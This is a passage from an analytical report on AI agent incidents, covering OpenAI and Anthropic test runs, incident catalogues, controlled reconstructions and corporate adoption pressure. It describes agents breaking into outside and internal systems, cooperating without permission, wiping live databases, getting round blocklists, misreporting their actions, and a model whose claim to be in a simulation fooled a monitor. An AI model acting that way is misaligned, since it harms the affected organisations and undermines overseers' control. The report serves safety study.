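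The argument is weaker for a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI might still have needed to know how dangerous the prototype was to use internally, and testing such a model can give early warning about later ones. But OpenAI had less reason to hurry, because no public launch depended on the result.

Lowering safeguards also makes the remaining controls more important. After the incident, OpenAI found that the software and instructions it uses in its public products could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym tests. Anthropic acknowledges that testing without safeguards is "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". By their own reasoning, then, the companies needed to check the containment with unusual care.

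Concern about affecting the tests doesn't explain why nobody was watching. A monitor that reads the agents' reasoning and alerts a person does not block requests, so OpenAI could have used one without lowering the agents' scores. Anthropic could also have checked that its contractor's machines were offline without changing the test.

It doesn't excuse the design of the tests either. ExploitGym's creators had warned that some tasks might be impossible, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI had also given some agents far more room to reason than its customers get, and agents that worked longer were more likely to join the board. A developer cannot always tell which tasks are impossible, but it can let an agent report that it is stuck and stop. In Anthropic's January case, Claude broke into other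 organisations' systems after it had tried to abandon its task and couldn't.

The decision of 27 June is hardest to justify on these grounds. Once agents were sharing information and attacking the systems around them, their results no longer showed what one model could do on the assigned task, so OpenAI would have lost little useful information by stopping the run. The same applies to restarting the tests in July before anyone had asked the earlier teams what they knew.

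Even well-run tests can miss dangerous behaviour. Anthropic concedes that its pre-release checks did not reveal misbehaviour as serious as that in its four cases. It had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and contained some signs that it was simulated and others that it was real. Developers therefore need controls that still work when a model passes its tests and then behaves differently.

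### What the companies changed

OpenAI has reduced its research systems' access to the internet and now runs risky code in more isolated environments, with two separate layers of network controls. It requires the reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol to be monitored in all training and tests that involve tools. The Next Web reports that the new monitoring adds 20% to the computing power OpenAI needs, which is a considerable expense for a company that trains large models.

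OpenAI calculates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitors using what it had learned from the incident. When Anthropic ran new monitors of this type on the three cases it had studied in depth, they missed the most worrying one, because the model repeatedly claimed that it was in a simulation and the monitor also treated this as true. A separate system that blocks dangerous actions as they happen reliably caught this behaviour.

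Anthropic has also imposed conditions on outside testers who use its unreleased models with reduced safeguards. Testers must normally keep tests off the internet and confirm before each test that it is offline. They must tell the model which targets are in scope, watch the test as it runs and end it if the model goes out of scope. Anthropic also wants them to check that each task has a solution. These rules address the mistakes in the Irregular cases, and Anthropic says it now follows them itself.

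OpenAI's most important organisational change is that responders are now expected to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert about it is false. In June, by contrast, staff apparently let a run continue unless they had a reason to stop it. OpenAI is also defining which behaviour staff must escalate, including unauthorised cooperation between agents, and who may stop a run or approve its restart. It left those questions unanswered in its account of May, June and July.

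The rule still depends on what counts as a false alert. The on-call staff in June attributed the suspicious activity to a hacking test, and staff under the new rule could dismiss a similar alert for the same reason. Anthropic has seen this in its training work, where human reviewers wrongly dismissed some warnings about flawed tasks as false positives.

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on its latest models intended for release, and moved staff to security and safety. On 26 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. In July, it had resumed testing two days after finding that agents had taken over an internal service. The pause suggests that OpenAI had become more cautious, though several state attorneys general were also putting pressure on it by that time.

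In its August report, OpenAI described two sets of tools it was still developing. One uses the company's own models to regularly test the security of its research systems. The other would let staff find and halt tests anywhere in the company by the type of agent or task. The second set could have saved time on 19 July, when staff had to find and stop the tests while agents were still moving through the company's cloud systems. It would have made no difference on 27 June, because the on-call staff advised letting the run continue.

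## Incident catalogues and controlled reconstructions

A single case, such as the deletion at PocketOS, cannot show whether the same thing happens at other firms. Researchers therefore catalogue and count incidents, and one group has recreated almost a hundred incidents to test what caused the harm.

### From stories to counts

Compiling an incident catalogue involves deciding which events belong in it, merging reports of the same event and labelling each event. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) searched 17 kinds of source, including news stories, court records and security advisories, and found 602 candidates. Merging duplicates left 487 records. Somebody suffered real harm in 184 of these. Most of the others are weaknesses that researchers demonstrated or reported without hurting anyone.

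Wang and colleagues built a smaller catalogue of 253 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. They used AI agents to find the incidents and compare each one with the most detailed source available. After these comparisons, they corrected 76 records, usually a number, a date or a model's name, and found that two incidents conflicted with their sources. One of the two was reported under a headline blaming an AI agent for deleting a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

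The catalogue contains 199 incidents in which the agent itself chose the harmful action. The facts of each could be verified, and each could be rebuilt without training a model. From 2025 to the first ten months of 2026, incidents with an attacker rose only from 50 to 59, while those without one rose from 13 to 77. Of the 199 incidents, 72 did harm in the real world, and 62 of those had no attacker, so a firm that prepares only for attackers would miss most of this harm. By contrast, 88 of the 89 incidents that researchers staged on commercial products involved an adversary, usually one who hid instructions in text that the agent read.

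The share of incidents without an attacker depends on which incidents a catalogue includes. Kumar and colleagues count no attacker in 34 of the 81 registry incidents (42%) in which generative AI agents did real harm, compared with 86% for Wang and colleagues. Much of the gap is probably because Wang and colleagues left out incidents in which an agent did what a malicious owner wanted.

The most common causes of the 72 harmful incidents were a wrong target (23) and unchecked authority (21). A wrong target means the agent acted on the wrong environment, database, file path, recipient, account or amount. For example, Claude Code removed the production systems of DataTalks.Club, an online community for people who work with data. Unchecked authority means the agent took a high-impact action without the confirmation, limit or narrower scope that a human process would require. In one case, coding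 agents published internal screenshots under employees' accounts.

The labellers used the second label only when no other cause fitted, so the 21 incidents probably understate how often excessive access contributed. An agent that breaks a code freeze, for example, falls under "instruction disregard" even if the firm had given it a key it did not need. Wang and colleagues also recommend least privilege as a safeguard against agents acting on the wrong target.

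### Reporting bias

Accidents may have risen from 13 to 77 because firms used more agents or journalists paid more attention, so the rise does not show that agents became more dangerous. Nobody knows how many agents ran without trouble in either year. Kumar and colleagues, whose employer sells security products for agents, warn that their counts depend on who publishes and that people seldom report controls that worked. One research website supplied 75 of the 336 records in their main group. Without it, the share of records with real harm rises from 24% to 31%, and without the ten largest sources it rises to 40%.

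METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions. Anthropic disclosed 21 of them in the technical reports that accompany its models, and METR found 18 in its own tests. A ranking of companies based on this list would partly reflect how openly they report incidents. METR adds that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies failed to notice or did not report.

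Reporting bias can make a control look effective. In the main group of Kumar and colleagues, 8% of the records about agents that needed approval involved real harm, compared with 54% of those about fully autonomous agents. But 23 of the 25 approval records are researchers' findings, which seldom have a victim. The other two describe real events, and both involved harm, as did 30 of the 33 real events with fully autonomous agents. Two records are too few to show whether approval works.

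In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Hasan and Biswas (2026) searched 16,586 GitHub issues, which are bug reports and complaints posted by users of coding tools, and found 547 failures during ordinary use, according to Wang and colleagues. This method catches failures too small for newspapers to report. In one case, a developer told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to add code to a live deployment without modifying any existing code, and it modified existing code anyway. But people who complain to a tool's maker have little reason to mention that their own employer gave the tool too much access.

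### Testing a blamed cause

A catalogue records what people blamed for an incident. To test whether they were right, Wang and colleagues rebuilt incidents offline in two versions. The incident version contains the blamed hazard, and the matched control is identical except that it lacks that hazard. They ran agents on the same task several times in each version. A program then inspected the files or the database to check whether the harm had occurred, without using the agent's own account, because agents often misreport what they did.

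The effect of the hazard is the difference between the two harm rates:

effect = P(harm | hazard present) − P(harm | hazard removed)

GPT-5.6-luna, an OpenAI model, caused harm in 64 of 357 incident runs (17.9%) and in 1 of 549 control runs (0.2%), so the hazards added about 17.7 percentage points to the harm rate. Subtracting the control rate accounts for damage an agent may do on a difficult task even without the blamed hazard. The estimate is fair only if the incident and control versions differ only in the hazard. A software comparison of their files, tools and instructions showed that 7 of the 108 rebuilds had no control that met this condition.

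In the reconstruction of the Replit deletion, the agent works on a demonstration program during a code freeze, and the user reports that the search for executives is broken. An agent that tries to fix the search will normally run the program's tests. The preview, test and production versions share one database, which is documented in a project file. The tests recreate the table of executives in that database, so running them wipes 1,206 live records. In the control, the tests create their tables in a temporary database, so the live records survive.

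Wang and colleagues report that current models wiped the live records in about half of the incident runs and in none of the 15 control runs. Results differed widely between models. GPT-5.6-luna left the records alone in all 66 of its runs. GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Sonnet 4.6 also did no harm in three runs each inside the commercial coding tools Codex and Claude Code, where they asked for permission because of the freeze. A firm might avoid this loss by choosing a more cautious model, but separating the databases would protect the records whichever model it used next.

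### Results across the rebuilds

Wang and colleagues ran five models on all 108 reconstructions, which cover 96 incidents. The table shows how often each model caused harm and, in brackets, how often it did so in the controls.

| Model | All rebuilds | Unchecked authority |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 18% (0%) | 32% (0%) |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 25% (0%) | 43% (2%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19% (1%) | 29% (3%) |
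| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 31% (1%) | 44% (3%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% (0%) | 43% (0%) |

Every model did more harm in the 19 rebuilds that involved unchecked authority than it did overall, and removing the hazard eliminated nearly all the harm for every model. Changing the model reduced harm much less. Differences between rebuilds explained 75% of the variation in harm rates, far more than the 2% explained by differences between models. On 63 of the rebuilds, a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, caused harm in 12% of its runs, compared with 15% to 35% for the other five models.

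These results matter for governance because firms control many of the hazards. A firm decides whether tests use the live database and whether a production key is in a file that the agent can read. If it removes that access, it depends much less on the model's judgment. However, the control condition removes whatever the original account blamed, which in some rebuilds is a malicious add-on or a hidden instruction rather than access. The overall figures therefore measure more than the effect of permissions.

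The claim that the rebuilds reproduced 89% of the reported harm is generous. The five models in the table did not reproduce 51 of the 108 cases. Older or weaker models then reproduced 23 of those, which suggests that current models no longer make some of the mistakes. Another 16 succeeded only in later rounds, for example after the researchers gave the agent more turns or added a missing product detail.

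### Rules, warnings and approvals

Wang and colleagues also used the reconstructions to compare safeguards. When a user had to confirm consequential actions, none of the five models caused harm in its 27 runs. These were ideal conditions for an approval step, because the "user" was a program that approved only what the task required. The human testers in Anthropic's study, by contrast, approved most dangerous commands. Confirmation can also reduce the share of tasks a model finishes. GPT-5.6-luna finished 7 of 27 tasks with confirmation and 94 of 234 without any safeguard, although the two figures cover different mixes of tasks. The other four models finished a larger share with confirmation.

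Checks in the software around the agent, such as narrow credentials, spending caps and lists of permitted actions, cut harm to between 2% and 5% of runs. When the researchers changed an action's form to get around these checks, harm occurred in 10% to 43% of runs. For instance, one check blocked a list of web addresses, but the agent fetched the forbidden data from an address not on the list.

To find out why agents caused harm, the researchers took the reconstructions in which each model caused harm most consistently and changed one thing at a time.

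| Change | Harm rate, lowest to highest of the five models |
|---|---|
| No change | 85–98% |
| Neutral note of the same length as the full warning | 83–98% |
| User's message repeats the rule | 67–80% |
| Note states the hazard | 58–82% |
| Note states the hazard and its consequence | 2–62% |

The full warning in the Replit rebuild told the agent that the tests would drop the production database. Claude Sonnet 4.6 responded best to such warnings and caused harm in only 1 of 40 runs. But people can only warn an agent about hazards they know of, and the founder of PocketOS did not know about the one he faced. A narrow credential requires less foresight, because it also blocks actions that nobody has thought of.

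Repeating a rule helped much less. Rules also failed in a reconstruction of the first step of the Hugging Face incident, when agents began to cooperate without permission. When a settings file listed a shared message board, 11 of the 35 agents that could not finish their task posted on it. None posted when the file listed a read-only copy instead. A separate version forbade agents to message each other but also included a sentence about scoring, and 39 of the 50 agents that could not finish posted anyway.

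The researchers then went back to the first harmful step in 208 runs and let the model choose again after a single change. In 63 runs, harm fell by at least half when they removed the task's request for that step or the pressure to take it. In 53, the agent had not seen the hazard, and a warning at either of two points also cut harm by at least half. People can fix both problems by changing the task or the environment. Model errors are also part of the explanation, because in another 42 runs the model persisted even with a warning immediately before the step. Of these runs, 37 involved Gemini 3.5 Flash or DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

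### Limits of the rebuilds

Wang and colleagues cannot show why a firm granted the access, because none of their reconstructions includes the person who connected the tests to the live database. That person may have been rushing to meet a deadline or may have accepted a supplier's default, and the agent would wipe the same 1,206 records either way.

The researchers also had no company logs. For the interruption at Amazon, public accounts describe Kiro's decision to delete and recreate the environment but not the conversation and tool outputs that led to it. The researchers had to guess the missing details, and GPT-5.6-luna never repeated the deletion in 33 runs of their reconstruction. This neither supports nor undermines Amazon's version of events, because the real session may have contained something that the reconstruction lacks. Different builders also make different guesses. When another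 model rebuilt 11 incidents from the same written records, only 6 of its versions matched the original reconstructions on whether the harm recurred.

Models also assigned the labels behind the catalogue's counts. Two models from different companies labelled each incident, and a third settled their disagreements. One of the researchers checked 30 random incidents and agreed with every attacker and cause label. In a harder test, the third model relabelled the 72 harmful incidents without seeing the earlier labels. It agreed with them on whether there was an attacker in 66 incidents, and on the cause in 55. Even if all six incidents with conflicting attacker labels did involve an attacker, at least 56 of the 72 would not, so the finding that most harm had no attacker still holds. The ranking of the two most common causes is much less certain, because they are only two incidents apart and the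 cause labels differed in 17.

### Tracing causes into the organisation

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes a scheme that aviation investigators use to trace an accident back to the organisation. It sorts causes into unsafe acts, the preconditions for those acts, unsafe supervision and organisational influences. At the invented booking firm, deleting the live tables would be the unsafe act, and the key that opened both databases would be a precondition. A manager who never reviewed the agent's access would count as unsafe supervision. An adoption goal that left teams no time to sort out access would be an organisational influence.

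Ezell and colleagues drew on methods of this kind for their framework, but its three categories do not cover the organisation. System factors are choices in building the agent, such as its training data and the software around the model. Contextual factors are the agent's task, tools and information. Cognitive errors are failures to observe, understand, decide or act correctly, though Ezell and colleagues do not claim that agents think like people. An investigator would record the booking firm's key as excessive tool access, a contextual factor, but would have no category for the manager or the adoption goal.

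The evidence they want companies to keep would help an investigator somewhat more. It includes how an agent gained access to each tool, and whether the credentials came from the user, the developer or an account the agent had created itself. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, recommends that insurers push for reports covering all three categories. It also includes the question of whether human oversight and escalation were in place and working.

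Salomon and colleagues start from the standing arrangement instead of the accident. They describe six recurring patterns in the permissions of coding agents:

| Pattern | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Unsafe agency configuration | Approval settings are too loose for the systems the agent can affect |
| Unreviewed installed capability | Plugins or extensions give the agent powers that the firm has not approved |
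| Over-broad connector authority | A link to another service allows more changes than the task needs |
| Unmediated credential access | The agent can read or reuse keys that are too powerful or last too long |
| Unobserved execution reach | The agent can take consequential actions that leave too little evidence |
| Collapsed environment boundaries | Ordinary development sessions can reach production |

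One arrangement can fit several patterns. Salomon and colleagues place their three developers, who had switched off approvals and could reach production databases, under the first and last patterns. The PocketOS key fits the fourth, and Replit's shared database fits the last. A firm can check for these patterns before anything goes wrong, whereas an incident catalogue's cause labels apply only afterwards. But Salomon and colleagues do not count how often each pattern occurs, and they acknowledge that the list is incomplete. The patterns, like the reconstructions, show dangerous access but not why a firm allowed it.

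The record they want firms to keep for each arrangement would provide more information about causes. It would list who is responsible for fixing the problem, who accepted the risk, what the agent was authorized to do, how long the exposure lasted and when any exception expires.

### What incident reports would need to record

Today's public reports do not contain enough information to count organisational causes. Kumar and colleagues could not determine which tools the agent had access to in any of their 487 records, and in 390 the sources did not show whether a control had worked.

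Official forms would not necessarily fill the gap. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares several. The European Commission's template covers what went wrong with the system and the likely cause. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, has more specific categories, such as human error and overreliance. For general-purpose models, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a summary by the law firm act legal, lists a root-cause analysis covering the model's outputs, inputs and any failed safeguards. A company could describe all of these without saying who gave the agent its access.

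Sidhu and colleagues propose a form with boxes for "organisational context" and "governance or policy gaps". Readers could count how often each box was ticked, but they couldn't tell a rushed team from one that accepted a supplier's default. Sidhu and colleagues also want firms to preserve more revealing records, such as documented safeguards, lists of assumed risks, and approval and escalation paths.

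Each explanation for missing controls requires different information in an incident report. The report would need to state the team's targets and bonuses, who bore the losses, whether a rival's launch had shortened a review, and when the firm had extended the agent's access. If the firm says it took a calculated risk, the report should also name the person who accepted it. This information is most useful when it comes from documents written before the accident, since people may explain their decisions differently afterwards.

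The firm that granted the access often writes the report and has reasons to omit such details. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents at AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

Researchers would also need the same information from firms that had no accident. Finding that 80% of the firms whose agents did serious damage had set adoption targets would mean little if 80% of all firms had set them. More incident reports would not provide this comparison. NASA runs a voluntary reporting system for aviation and, as Kumar and colleagues note, warns that its reports cannot be used to estimate how often events happen. Firms' own access records could provide the comparison, because firms can keep them whether or not anything goes wrong.

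## Adoption targets and speed pressure inside firms

Incident reports seldom mention the targets a team was trying to meet when it gave an agent access. Some of that information comes from leaked announcements, employees who talk to reporters, and companies that open their records to researchers. These sources show clearly that some firms push their staff hard to use agents, but much less about how that push affects controls.

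### What a token count rewards

Several large technology companies have measured employees' AI use in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. OpenAI estimates that a token is about four characters and that a prompt of one or two sentences is about 30 tokens, according to *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026).

An agent uses far more tokens than a person typing questions into a chatbot, because the model reads the task and the results so far before writing each step. Munis reports that the top-ranked user at Meta consumed 281 billion tokens in 30 days. That is equivalent to about 3,600 short prompts every second, more than anyone could type.

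A firm that ranks its staff by how many tokens they use gives them no credit for limiting what an agent can reach. An engineer who spends a morning replacing an old production key with one that grants less access may use no tokens. An approval step lowers the engineer's token count because the agent waits while a person reads the request, so switching off approvals raises it, as does starting ten more agents. Some controls do add to the count, such as a second agent that checks the first one's work.

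### Amazon

Amazon set a target for more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week, and early in 2026 it began tracking token consumption on internal leaderboards. The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards* relays a Financial Times report that some employees were running unnecessary tasks to raise their token counts. They used MeshClaw, an in-house tool for creating agents that can start code deployments, sort email and act in workplace apps such as Slack.

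The same tool could therefore inflate an employee's AI usage numbers and change production systems. None of the reports describes a needless task that deployed code or damaged a system, and the only cost they mention is the computing bill. Such tasks may still expose company information. In *Amazon Employees Forced to Hit Quotas on AI Use*, Wilkins quotes an Amazon employee who boasted on an anonymous message board about having ten agents analyse a project manager's Slack messages. Amazon defended MeshClaw as a tool that thousands of employees use to automate repetitive work, and said the company was committed to "safe, secure and responsible" AI.

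Amazon also told employees that token counts would not affect their performance reviews, but some doubted it. "Managers are looking at it," one told the Financial Times, and said that tracking usage "creates perverse incentives". Another employee told 404 Media that they had cheated their way up a leaderboard after managers complained about how little the employee used AI. Tech Newsday's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard* (2026) reports that the complaint came during a performance review.

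Both sides could be right, since a manager can bring up a number that doesn't count toward the formal rating. Employees who expect their manager to look at the number will try to raise it either way. Fear was not the only motive, though. The employee who cheated called it "the most fun I've had at work", and many colleagues asked Amazon to bring the leaderboard back.

By early June 2026 Amazon had shut down this leaderboard, KiroRank, which scored employees on their use of the coding agent Kiro. The internal announcement said the leaderboard had achieved its goal of making staff aware of what AI could do. However, according to HRD's *Amazon shuts down AI leaderboard after 'tokenmaxxing'*, Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president who had led the review of the shopping website's outages in March, said it had been well intended but had driven up costs. He told staff, "Please don't use AI just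 for the sake of using AI."

Amazon said publicly that KiroRank was a beta dashboard built by a group of employees and "not a formal or approved tool", according to heise online's *Too much tokenmaxxing?*. Amazon thereby distanced itself from the leaderboard but not from the 80% target. It also said it doesn't require teams to use AI. That may be literally true, but its senior managers had been promoting Kiro for months. In November 2025, Treadwell and another senior vice president signed a memo making Kiro the company's recommended AI development tool, according to The Star's *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors', memo shows* (2025).

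Amazon now uses a measure called "normalised deployments", which HRD describes as tracking engineers who regularly use AI to write useful code. This measure is harder to inflate with pointless tasks. If it counts deployments, however, it could put more pressure on controls than counting tokens did, because a hurried deployment can break production rather than just waste money.

### Meta, Salesforce and the case for pushing

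Meta's best-known leaderboard also came from an employee. "Claudeonomics", named after Anthropic's Claude, tracked token use across a workforce of more than 85,000 and gave the top 250 users titles such as "Token Legend". Some employees kept agents running for hours to raise their totals. The dashboard went offline in April 2026, two days after The Information reported on it. A notice said that someone had shared its data outside the company. Meta told Munis that the employee had removed it at their own discretion and that "Meta did not request this action."

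Meta's management had also applied pressure. In 2025 its head of personnel told employees that "AI-driven impact" would be a "core expectation" in 2026, and in January the company changed its review system to offer top performers bonuses of around 200%. It also had an official token dashboard for software engineers. Munis does not report that token counts affected the bonuses, and "impact" could mean results rather than usage. But Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, publicly approved of heavy spending on tokens, advising, "Keep doing it. No limit." He said his best engineer spent the equivalent of their salary on tokens and was five to ten times more productive.

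Salesforce, which sells business software, used a milder scheme. 404 Media's *Salesforce's Internal AI Leaderboard Has Teams Competing for Little Trophies* describes screenshots of a dashboard of each team's AI use and a ranking of teams by the badges their members had earned on AI training courses. Viewers could click to see who had not earned one. An employee said staff believed AI use already affected performance ratings or soon would. A spokesperson said the boards had nothing to do with performance and were not meant to encourage competition, but the company declined to put a statement on the record.

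Awarding a badge for finishing a course does not encourage employees to leave agents running overnight, but it did not guarantee use either. Only about a third of employees had completed the lowest-level course, and use of Agentforce, Salesforce's own platform for building agents, had fallen by more than 60% in various teams.

Managers have a reasonable argument for such schemes. Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, criticised Amazon's approach in Roytburg's *'That doesn't sound very healthy'* (2026), but he also said that most people won't try new ways of working without an incentive. A firm that wants to know whether staff have tried a tool can count users without ranking them. Jake Paul, an analyst at the research firm Kyle and Co, told SHRM, an association for human resources staff, that "Are they using it?" is a question about adoption, while "tokens per quarter" is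 a measure of performance, and that firms should not treat them alike.

Concerns about cost seem to have restrained these schemes more than concerns about security. Treadwell complained about costs, and Uber used up its 2026 token budget in four months, according to heise online. None of the companies is reported to have ended a leaderboard because of what its agents could access.

### An order to double output

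Staff accounts show how people felt about a target, but researchers need several years of a firm's records to find out what happened to checking. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses such records from a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code, which colleagues can inspect before somebody merges it into the main version.

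He and colleagues followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer's monthly pull requests rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Developers do not seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. In this respect the target worked much better than Amazon's token count.

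Reviewers could not keep up. The total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level while the number of people reviewing them rose to 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company relied increasingly on AI programs to review the code:

| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | By the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
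| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 by April 2026. The number with no human review rose ninefold, from about 11 to about 99. But the number that a person reviewed also more than doubled, from 89 to about 211, and the number with a written comment rose from 39 to about 65.

The company's engineers therefore did more checking in total, though it covered a smaller share of the code. This differs from the multitask model, in which a bonus for delivery makes people do less control work. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. It seems more likely that reviewers were short of time than that they had stopped caring. An approval without comment isn't always careless, since the reviewer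 may have read the change closely and found nothing wrong.

The findings on review time are also mixed. He and colleagues compared pull requests that the company labelled as written by AI with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. Those labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer from the first human review to the end of the process and drew about 9% more human comments. They were no less likely to get a human review, so reviewers were evidently still checking AI-written code.

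But the company avoided some of the delay by sending a smaller share of its pull requests to human reviewers. Its overall times recovered as a result, even though human review remained slower. Before volume surged, 90% of merged pull requests with a written human comment were finished within about 63 hours. That time peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026. Late in the study, the company began routing some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval.

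The extra speed did not cause an obvious drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix to the same project than a new feature. This is the best evidence against the claim that speed weakens checking enough to cause harm. Much of the human review the company gave up may have caught little, or the AI reviewers may have caught the same faults.

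However, these measures would miss many governance failures. Engineers reverse a change when they notice that something has broken, but a key with too much access breaks nothing until somebody misuses it. A pull request that gave an agent such a key could stay in the code for years without anyone reversing it. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures also miss incidents and many defects, and that the company may have labelled safer changes as AI-written.

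It is also unclear how much of the shift in review the target caused. Output rose by only about 10% at the time of the announcement, and most of the later growth came as developers used AI more. Everyone received the target on the same day and got automated review at about the same time. The company might have automated its reviews without a target, because AI reviewers had become available.

### Where the extra code gets stuck

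AI coding tools have increased new code much more than releases of finished software, which suggests that firms have not generally responded to faster coding by dropping checks. If they had, releases should have risen almost as much as new code. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) covered more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and compared each one who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier. The full set of tools, including agents that work unattended, raised the number of commits, or saved sets of changes, by 180%, the number of projects a developer worked on by 50%, and releases of finished software by only 30%.

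Demirer and colleagues attribute this gap to the work that people still do, such as reviewing pull requests and preparing launches. They estimate that AI's output and human effort are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. Suppose a release needs code, U, and human work, H, and that both matter equally. A simplified, one-stage version of their model is then:

Y = (½·U⁻³ + ½·H⁻³)^(−1/3)

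Y is the number of releases, and Y, U and H all start at 1. If AI raises U to 2.8, Y rises to only 1.24, and even unlimited code would raise it to no more than 1.26. But if the firm keeps U at 2.8 and also halves the human work each release requires, which has the same effect as doubling H, Y rises to 2.27.

A manager with a release target therefore gains little from a faster coding agent but a lot from asking people to do less work. Some of these cuts may be harmless, such as automating release notes, but the human work also includes review. Under the model, this is why review would come under pressure. The study's results suggest that, on average, developers had not fully given in to this pressure, because releases would otherwise have risen further.

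That inference is uncertain because releases may also wait for design, marketing or a fixed schedule. The number of lines developers wrote rose about seventeenfold, so they may have put more code into each release and read it less carefully. Demirer and colleagues did not measure how carefully anyone reviewed the code. They could judge quality only indirectly, from ratings and downloads, and their data do not cover software that companies build for internal use.

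*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed 239 developers, and 77.8% said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. This supports the finding that reviewers are overloaded, although it relies on the developers' own impressions.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations with AI projects. Someone other than the contributor reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI, the same share as in early 2024, before agents were in use. The review rate for AI-written pull requests was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, so a small number of prolific people probably account for it. Among contributors the study calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50% to below 30%.

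A firm-wide average could thus look healthy even if a few people run many agents with little supervision. Those people would also rank high on a token leaderboard.

### Rewards and staffing for control work

None of the reports on Amazon, Meta or Salesforce mentions a badge, bonus or ranking for removing an old key or refusing a risky change. This is weak evidence that no such rewards exist, because the reporters were writing about AI use and had little reason to ask about them. Nobody appears to have published a study comparing the pay or promotion of engineers who do control work with that of engineers who ship features.

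He and colleagues recommend that firms set targets for how much code people review, and how thoroughly, alongside targets for output. Employees could game these targets too, since a reviewer who approves everything without reading it still achieves full coverage. A firm would learn more by occasionally inserting a dangerous request, contained so that it can do no harm, and counting how many reviewers refuse it, much as Anthropic did with its paid testers.

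There is similarly little evidence about cuts to review and security staff. Quinn objected that Amazon was laying off the people who would have to review changes, but the reports give no figure for reviewers or security staff. 404 Media reported that Salesforce laid off people working on Agentforce and other products, but didn't say whether any of them worked on controls. At the company that doubled its output, reviewers became overloaded even though their number had grown by half by the end of the study. Anthropic moved engineers into security work.

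Engineers objected before the Challenger launch, but there is no public evidence that managers overruled similar warnings from security teams in the incidents involving AI agents. In the closest record of a security decision, OpenAI's on-call staff themselves advised that the test run could continue. In the case from Salomon and colleagues, three developers switched off approvals for their own convenience. Security staff may lack influence more because nobody consults them than because managers reject their advice, though private disputes would rarely become public.

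### From pressure to excessive access

Strong evidence from several companies shows that firms press their staff to use agents, and executives have publicly confirmed parts of it. Shopify, which provides software for online shops, reportedly made effective AI use a "fundamental expectation" of every employee, and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase reportedly dismissed engineers who did not adopt its AI tools. It is also fairly clear that this pressure leads some people to run agents they don't need.

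Only a few cases link adoption targets and speed pressure to excessive access. The clearest is the three developers who switched off approvals to work faster. But Salomon and colleagues do not report a target or a bonus, and people dislike interruptions even when nobody is measuring their output.

Kiro deleted a live environment at AWS only weeks after the memo promoting it, but adoption targets may not explain why it had the access to do so. The memo is not reported to have mentioned permissions, and AWS gave AI tools their operator's permissions, so Kiro would have had the same access in a team with no target. Amazon's records might show whether the engineer was trying to meet a target.

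In March 2026, shortly before Meta's leaderboard became public, one of the company's in-house agents posted advice on an internal forum without an employee's approval, and a colleague followed it. This gave employees access to sensitive company and customer information, according to Axios' *Welcome to the AI agent arms race* (2026). Meta said it had no evidence that anyone had looked at the data. The agent lacked an effective approval step, but no public information links that gap to Meta's expectations about AI use.

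Pressure might also lead to broad access indirectly, by leaving staff too little time to limit it. Interviews by Miller and colleagues (2026), cited by He and colleagues, found that a mandate can defeat its own purpose if it raises expectations without giving staff time to learn the tools. Engineers who have no time to learn a tool probably have no time to request narrower access for it either, but the interviews were about productivity, not access.

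A large firm that has already decided to introduce an adoption target could test the link between targets and weak controls by choosing at random which teams receive the target first and which receive it six months later. During those six months, it would use system records to compare how many agents in each group hold production credentials, how many have approvals switched off, how long access reviews take and how many temporary exceptions remain open. Random order matters because eager teams may adopt agents early and also care less about controls. Staggering the start would separate the target's effect from the effects of events that reach every team, such as the release of a better model. He and colleagues could not do this because they had a single start date.

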